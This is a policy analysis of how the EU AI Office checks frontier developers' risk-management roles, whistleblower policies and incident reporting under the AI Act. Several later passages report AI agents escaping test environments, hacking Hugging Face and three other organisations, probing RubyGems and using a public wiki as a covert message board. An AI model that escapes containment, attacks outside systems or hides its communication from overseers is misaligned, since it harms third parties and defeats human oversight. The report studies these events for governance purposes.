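These signs are only examples, so a company doesn't have to show all of them, but it can't treat protection from retaliation as optional. The chapter's recitals leave the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive fully in force, and companies must obey it whether or not they have signed the Code. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter still thought existing legal protection was too limited and recommended a dedicated channel for reports to the AI Office, which the office has since opened.

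The first and third signs are hard to observe but probably matter most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leadership commitment and incentives often affect how risk policies work in practice. If a company promotes the people who ship models on time and passes over those who delay them, employees will learn from this, regardless of the commitments in the Framework. The Future of Life Institute's comparison does not cover how any developer pays or promotes its risk assessors. Its reviewers criticised Mistral in particular for the tone set by its leaders, who consistently play down the risks of advanced AI.

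### Whistleblower policies compared

The institute also scored whistleblower policies on 29 criteria, which it drew from international standards, the EU directive and concerns specific to AI. Each criterion is worth up to ten points. A company gets no points where the institute found no information, so a low score can mean that its policy is poor or undisclosed.

| Developer | Is the full policy public? | Anonymous reporting | Average score out of 10 | Recent disputes about critics, up to June 2026 |
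|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, and investigators can reply without learning who made the report | 5.7 | None known since mid-2025 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No points for a two-way anonymous channel | 5.4 | Dismissal of an executive |
| Google | No, but its code of conduct is public and it described the policy to the institute | No points for a two-way anonymous channel | 5.6 | Tribunal claim by an AI engineer |
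| Meta | No, and rules on AI risks are still in development | Promised in its framework, but no points for a two-way channel | 4.7 | Enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement |
| xAI | No | No points for a two-way anonymous channel | 1.0 | No retaliation case listed, but staff leaked internal documents in 2025 |
| Mistral | No, though it says it has one | Says that users can report anonymously | 0.5 | None found |
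| Microsoft and Amazon | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The small gaps between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mean little, because the scores are not very precise. For example, Anthropic received no points for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, even though complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member, according to the institute's own summary of its policy.

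Differences on individual criteria are more useful. OpenAI was the only company to get any points for acknowledging a report within seven days, and the only one to get full marks for giving feedback within three months. Anthropic and Google got high marks for ensuring that confidentiality agreements can't stop staff from reporting safety problems, while Meta got none.

Who receives a report also matters. Under the rules that Meta is developing, all reports will ultimately reach the internal governance function and the two people who decide on releases, the chief AI officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who believes that these two approved a dangerous model would therefore be complaining to them, which could discourage even an anonymous report.

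None of the nine companies received points for publishing data on how well its whistleblowing system works, such as how many reports it receives or how quickly it investigates them. The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are more open about internal whistleblowing. Such openness can include annual statistics. Without them, outsiders who read an AI developer's policy can't tell whether anyone uses it.

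Under the institute's best-practice guidance, at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its comparison also lacks survey results on this for any developer. In 2025 xAI said it would publish an employee survey about important future developments in AI, which is a different subject from whether employees feel safe criticising a release.

### What the disputes reveal

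The disputes in the table are weak evidence about systemic risk, because most concern other subjects and the companies contest some of the accounts. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. The engineer suing Google says it dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

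The facts of the Meta case are clearer. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Her agreement was not about the safety of AI models, but an employee considering criticising a release could easily conclude that Meta pursues its critics.

Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. This commitment is a better sign than a general promise not to retaliate, because former employees can check whether the company keeps to it. The lack of known retaliation cases at Mistral is less informative, because it might mean that the company treats critics well, that nobody has complained, or that complaints have stayed inside the company.

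### Staff concerns at OpenAI and Anthropic

The most direct recent evidence about risk culture at the two companies is an Axios article of 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff who understood the possible consequences of a release feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several employees of frontier AI companies thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

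An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so has downsides. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

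The report shows that serious disagreement exists and that some of the people closest to the models doubt their leaders' priorities. It can't show how common these doubts are, because the sources were not a random sample, some worked outside the two companies, and Mills does not give a separate count for each company. Worried people also have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist.

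The evidence on culture is mixed. Open debate about whether to release or even train models is an example of the second sign of a healthy culture, and a company where nobody objected would be more worrying. The fear that executives will choose profits counts against the first and third signs. Someone who talks to a journalist may have lost faith in the internal channels, but may also have used them. The published account describes no retaliation.

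Both companies answered mainly by describing how they handle models. Their answers are relevant, since a delayed training run is a real setback, but they do not address whether executives listen to their staff. An anonymous survey of all employees, with results for the safety teams shown separately, would be much better evidence of that. If either company has run one, the AI Office could ask for the results.

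### Independent reviews of the published frameworks

Outside researchers have compared developers' documents with the Code, or with similar standards, at least four times.

| Review | What it covered | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, July 2025 | Documents from more than a dozen companies | Third draft of the Code | Relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures; no scores |
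| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Eight companies, five of them with a framework | Final Code, including Commitment 8 | No scores for Commitment 8; overall grades from C+ to D- |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, December 2025 | Twelve frameworks | 65 criteria based on other high-risk industries | Scores from 34% to 8%, with a median of 18% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Nine companies, five of them with a framework | Experts' judgement, with the Code and US state laws as background | Overall scores from 2.66 to 0.33, where an A+ is worth 4.3 |

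In a mapping published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Stelling and colleagues collected excerpts from frameworks, model cards and other documents and placed them beside each measure in the draft. They found precedents for most of the measures, which weakens the objection that the drafters were asking for things no company did. But a relevant excerpt may cover only part of a measure, and the researchers said they did not assess legal compliance. The Oxford group followed this in April 2026 with *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*.

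The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison is closer to Commitment 8. It was part of a safety index, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced on 2 December. The index's expert reviewers used public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies (Fortune, 2025). The comparison found that none of the five companies with a framework described an auditor who would tell the board whether risk management was adequate. The audits it found at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly concerned security.

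*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies. Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest. On governance, the median was 20%, but a company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have received 75%. This gap was the widest in the four areas that SaferAI assessed, so most companies could improve a lot by copying arrangements that a competitor has already published. At least half of the companies scored zero on the criterion for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

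For the 2026 index, seven experts graded companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades. In governance and accountability, which covers company structure and whistleblowing, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. xAI and Mistral failed. The overall scores also reflect matters outside Commitment 8, such as military work and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

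The SaferAI study and both of the institute's comparisons point to weak independent checks on decision-makers. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be, because the institute produced two of them and its 2026 index uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence. However, most of the basic facts are easy to verify, since anyone can check whether a framework mentions an auditor.

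The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, though the institute also used information that companies chose to give it. They did not have the full Frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office. This matters especially for resources and culture, because a company can promise "sufficient resources" and then refuse every request for more staff. SaferAI acknowledges that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that it scored whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was.

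Some of the documents were also old. In the late-2025 comparison, the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta frameworks all predated the start of the EU duties in August 2025, and the institute judged Google partly on a version Google had already replaced. The 2026 index likewise reports that xAI's framework does not mention audits, which was true of the August 2025 version but not of the December one. The institute also judged OpenAI's governance on the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had published its framework for regulators six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

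## How the AI Office checks the allocations

Unlike outside reviewers, the AI Office can read signatories' full Frameworks. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand answers from developers, and it has sent at least two rounds of formal requests. None of the publicly known questions is about who holds the four responsibilities. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no finding, binding commitment or fine.

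### A year of informal supervision

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges in which it assesses a provider's compliance and clarifies questions. The European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026, and to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

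In a European Commission text on EUbusiness, the AI Office promised to work closely with providers in the first year, especially those that follow the Code. The Commission also said that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they keep to the Code. An official asking who monitors a signatory's risks can therefore cite Commitment 8 instead of arguing from the general wording of Article 55.

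The AI Office also has the name of at least one person at each signatory, because someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, should sign the form. But that person may have no part in managing systemic risk.

An informal conversation can be a good way to discover that someone holds a role without doing its work. For example, an official might ask a chief risk officer which tests they questioned before the last release and find that the officer doesn't know. The official would not find this in the Framework, and asking by formal letter would give the company's lawyers time to prepare a better answer.

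Because the checks are informal, however, outsiders don't find out what the officials asked or whether the company changed anything. Mätzler recalls supervision in this period as very cooperative. That could mean officials solved problems quickly or accepted weak answers, and the public record doesn't show which.

### The signatory taskforce

The AI Office also chairs a joint taskforce of the signatories, which the European Commission says is meant to help them apply the Code coherently. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that the taskforce, whose members included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, first met on 30 January 2026 and was to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research.

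The taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on the unclear parts of Measure 8.1, such as how independent an "independent body" has to be. It would be less suited to checking one company's arrangements, because few companies would admit failings, such as a risk committee that never meets, in front of their competitors. There is no public sign that the taskforce has discussed Commitment 8.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

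The Commission has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models. Christoph describes the first three as escalating steps, all backed by fines.

| Power | What it allows | What it could show about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information (Article 91) | Demanding documents and answers | Whether people did the jobs that the Framework gives them |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Testing a model, with access to source code if necessary | Whether the company's own testers missed something |
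| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Ordering a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to withdraw or recall a model | Little that is new, though an order could make a company fill a role |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Whatever the Commission collected to prove the breach |

The Commission may evaluate a model if the information it has is insufficient, or if the scientific panel issues a formal alert about systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

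Before asking for access to a model or ordering a measure, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. A company without an independent monitor could, for instance, promise to appoint one. Once binding, that commitment would be much harder to abandon than one in the company's Framework, which the company can rewrite.

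Reports differ on the maximum penalty for ignoring a request or giving a false answer. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) applies the 3% limit to these failures too. This matches Article 101, which lists them alongside breaches of the main duties, so a company faces the same maximum fine for lying about its risk committee as for failing to manage the risk.

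The European Commission set out the procedure in a separate regulation, 2026/1755. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026 and covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects experts, and how it opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider can see the Commission's file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings.

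The Commission had invited comments on a draft implementing regulation between 12 March and 9 April 2026. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the access powers could be broad and that the draft tightly structured the rights of defence. According to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, the draft would let the Commission ask for source code, model weights and infrastructure, and take interim measures in urgent cases.

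These rights matter in a dispute about roles. If the Commission concluded that a company's auditor was not actually doing audits, it would have to give reasons based on more than an official's impression from a meeting, and the company could respond with audit reports.

### How to find a role that exists only on paper

A request for information is the step most likely to reveal that someone cannot do the role the Framework assigns them. For example, a developer's Framework might make a chief risk officer responsible for support and monitoring, while in practice the researchers send the officer the test results a week after each launch. The Framework would meet the condition, and nobody could see the problem by reading it.

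The AI Office could ask the company for:

- the message with which the researchers sent the officer the results, including its date
- any objection the officer made, and the reply
- the officer's requests for staff or computing power, and what happened to them
- the papers that the directors received before the launch

One gap in these records would mean little, since people settle many disagreements by talking. But if the records of four releases showed no sign of the officer's involvement, the company would need a good explanation. The records also have to date from the time of the releases, because minutes written after the AI Office's letter arrived are much weaker evidence.

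Evaluating the model could indirectly help officials check the allocations. If outside experts quickly find a dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed, officials have good reason to ask who checked those tests. But an evaluation can't show whether a committee met, and even a careful monitor will miss things.

A company's documents may show less about whether a role exists in practice than its staff know. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool that lets people working with model providers securely report possible violations. Through it, the office can hear from people whom a company would not choose to send to a meeting. For example, a member of the risk team could report that the chief risk officer never sees results in time.

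The European Commission launched two other channels alongside it. Firms that build on a model can report its provider, and anyone can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The channel for firms covers suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. These firms may notice poor documentation or weak security, but they are unlikely to know who attends the developer's risk committee. The Commission promises to keep submissions through all three channels confidential, so the public may never learn that a report led the AI Office to question a developer.

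### When the first requests went out

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while other reports give 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed the requests in an interview published on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so 29 August is not the date they were announced. She said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

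Her account fits Mätzler's date, which is the best available because his firm deals with the AI Office on behalf of providers. The news site Forkast gives the later date, a Saturday, without explaining where it came from. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the Commission also confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September.

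### Who received them and what they asked

There were two sets of questions, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Many reports mention more than 30 recipients, but Euractiv gives this figure only for the copyright questions. The number of companies that received the safety questions is not public.

Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. She said others had received none because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Cornelißen cites a report by Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, that the requests went mainly to firms without such contact.

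Forkast names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. This is doubtful for OpenAI and Anthropic, since the Commission said it was in close contact with both and, by mid-September, had not said whether either had received a formal request. The AI Office may well have left out the companies that had told it the most about themselves when it sent its requests in August.

Virkkunen described four subjects in the safety questions:

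- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- how they take account of safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

None of these questions is about who oversees, owns, monitors or audits systemic risk. The third comes closest, because someone has to decide whether to accept an outsider's advice, but a company could describe its process without mentioning an executive.

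The full text of the requests is not public, but Mätzler gives their title as "Simple request for information". The extra questions on Article 55 may not have covered roles, since that article doesn't mention any. The AI Office may have asked about roles in the unpublished questions or in its dialogues, and the Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 suggests that its officials are interested in the subject.

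A request also doesn't imply that a company did anything wrong. The certification company Nemko notes that the requests don't disclose enforcement findings.

### Three levels of checking

The AI Office can check an allocation by reading the document that sets it out, by looking for records that people did their jobs, and by examining what they did when something went wrong. The public has some evidence of what the documents say and how people responded to problems, but very little of whether they did the jobs they were assigned.

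| What to check | What the AI Office has or can get | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| The document | Each signatory's full Framework | Summaries and company policies, some without any names or bodies |
| Records that someone exercised the role | Minutes, approvals, audit reports and Model Reports | A few company accounts of release decisions |
| Conduct in an incident | Incident reports and answers to the October requests | Company statements, press reports and outside research |

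An official can compare a Framework with the four conditions in an afternoon and see, for example, whether the same executive runs research and monitors its risks. The Commission has not published the result of any such comparison, so the issue of OpenAI's missing auditor may have been resolved long ago without the public knowing.

At the second level, OpenAI's account of the GPT-6 Astra release is some of the best public evidence available, but it doesn't identify who made the decision or mention the directors. No public source shows that the AI Office has asked any developer for such records.

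An incident is the hardest test, because the company can't prepare for it the way it prepares for a launch. An incident also produces evidence the company doesn't control, such as the victim's logs. But a single incident is a small sample, and even a well-run company can have one through bad luck.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's production systems.

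Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post". He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The Commission does not seem to have answered Benifei directly. However, Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* both confirm that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, which partly answers him. He could still be right if the report arrived after the blog post. He may also not have known of the report because it was confidential, in which case his complaint about OpenAI would be unfair.

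The timing matters for Commitment 8 because the risk owner is responsible for responding to serious incidents. To judge how the roles worked, the AI Office would need to know who at OpenAI first understood what had happened, who decided to report it and when the overseers learned of it. It would also want to know whether anyone outside the research teams had checked the test environment beforehand. The Commission has not published any of this information.

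### The incidents that OpenAI may not have reported

Two other cases provide further, though unclear, evidence of how OpenAI decides what to report. On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the incident. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

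In the other case, OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this either. Cornelißen, however, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. As they stand, the two accounts contradict each other, perhaps because the report was late or informal.

The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report on the wiki had arrived. Cornelißen also cites The Next Web, a technology news site, which reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident. If they also waited weeks to tell the AI Office, it would be hard to say they reported the incident "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

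OpenAI has a defence, because the Act is not very clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was serious enough to report but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since it reported what looks like its worst incident and left out at least one other.

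Someone at the company has to choose between a narrow and a broad reading, and the AI Office could ask whether an executive outside research took part in that choice. In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework to speed up its incident reports, which suggests that the old procedure was too slow.

### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

By 9 October the Commission had formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about attacks by their AI systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office wrote to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

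This is the clearest public case of the office moving from informal contact to a formal demand. It also shows a limit of the dialogues, since the Commission had been talking to both companies for months and still didn't have what it needed when something went wrong.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these were the October questions or a follow-up.

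Again, none of the published questions is about roles. A company describing the changes it made could mention a new committee or a new head of testing, but it could also mention only firewalls and test procedures.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also presents the case as a test of whether the law covers models that escape a test environment.

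The research exemption is a serious obstacle to enforcement, but probably not a complete one. Article 55 makes providers assess systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it, so it would be odd if they could ignore an escape that happened during development. The exemption is also harder to rely on if one of the models was already on the EU market. Still, a court could read the exemption more broadly, and the Commission might then be unable to act on a failure during testing by the people responsible.

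### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Stan reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Christoph had already described the AI Office as significantly under-resourced, and cited a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has since added to the office's workload by making it also supervise many AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

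The Commission says it prepared for August by setting up "the structures and competencies" it needed. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Forkast also describes a hiring surge at the AI Office.

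Outside experts can do much of the work of testing models, but the case for relying on them is less convincing for allocations of responsibility. The panel's members are AI experts, and they won't necessarily notice that an audit committee is a formality, even if they can find a flaw in a biosecurity test. The office needs a few people who have worked in corporate governance or bank supervision, and the published staffing figures don't show whether it has them.

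Checking allocations doesn't take many people. Only a small number of companies provide the most advanced models, and two or three experienced officials could read all their Frameworks and ask for the minutes. The main difficulty may be that other work takes priority. Before the office's enforcement powers took effect, Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected it to begin with problems that many providers share, such as safety and security. After a summer in which AI agents escaped, officials will probably spend any spare time on incident reports.

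In an open letter to EU leaders, a group of civil society organisations and researchers, including Pour Demain, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these claims, for example about computing power and test results. The same concern applies to a Framework, in which a company describes its own management, though verifying that description would take little effort.

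### Whether the Commission has moved too slowly

The letter's signatories also want the Commission to follow its requests with every further step, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. On 11 September, Commission official Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a possible recall to particular incidents before.

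The pace so far does not look unusually slow for the Commission. It sent its first requests about three weeks after gaining its powers. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fine in the first year. He thinks those early proceedings still made other platforms take the law more seriously. The AI Office started with less experience and fewer people than the team behind those cases.

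A slow investigation is more of a problem when a role is unfilled. Investigating an incident can still be useful if it takes a year, but a company with no independent monitor may release several models in that time. The AI Office can raise the vacancy before opening a formal case, and if the company agreed, they could fix it through dialogue within weeks.

### The proceedings that may come

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies.

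Even if a case concerned failed risk assessment rather than Commitment 8, the Commission would have to establish why nobody stopped the tests in time. The companies' Frameworks should name the people responsible for doing so. If a company replied that its monitoring executive had approved the test environment, the Commission could ask to see the approval. If the company had no such executive, that would help explain the failure, and the company might offer a binding commitment to fill the role.
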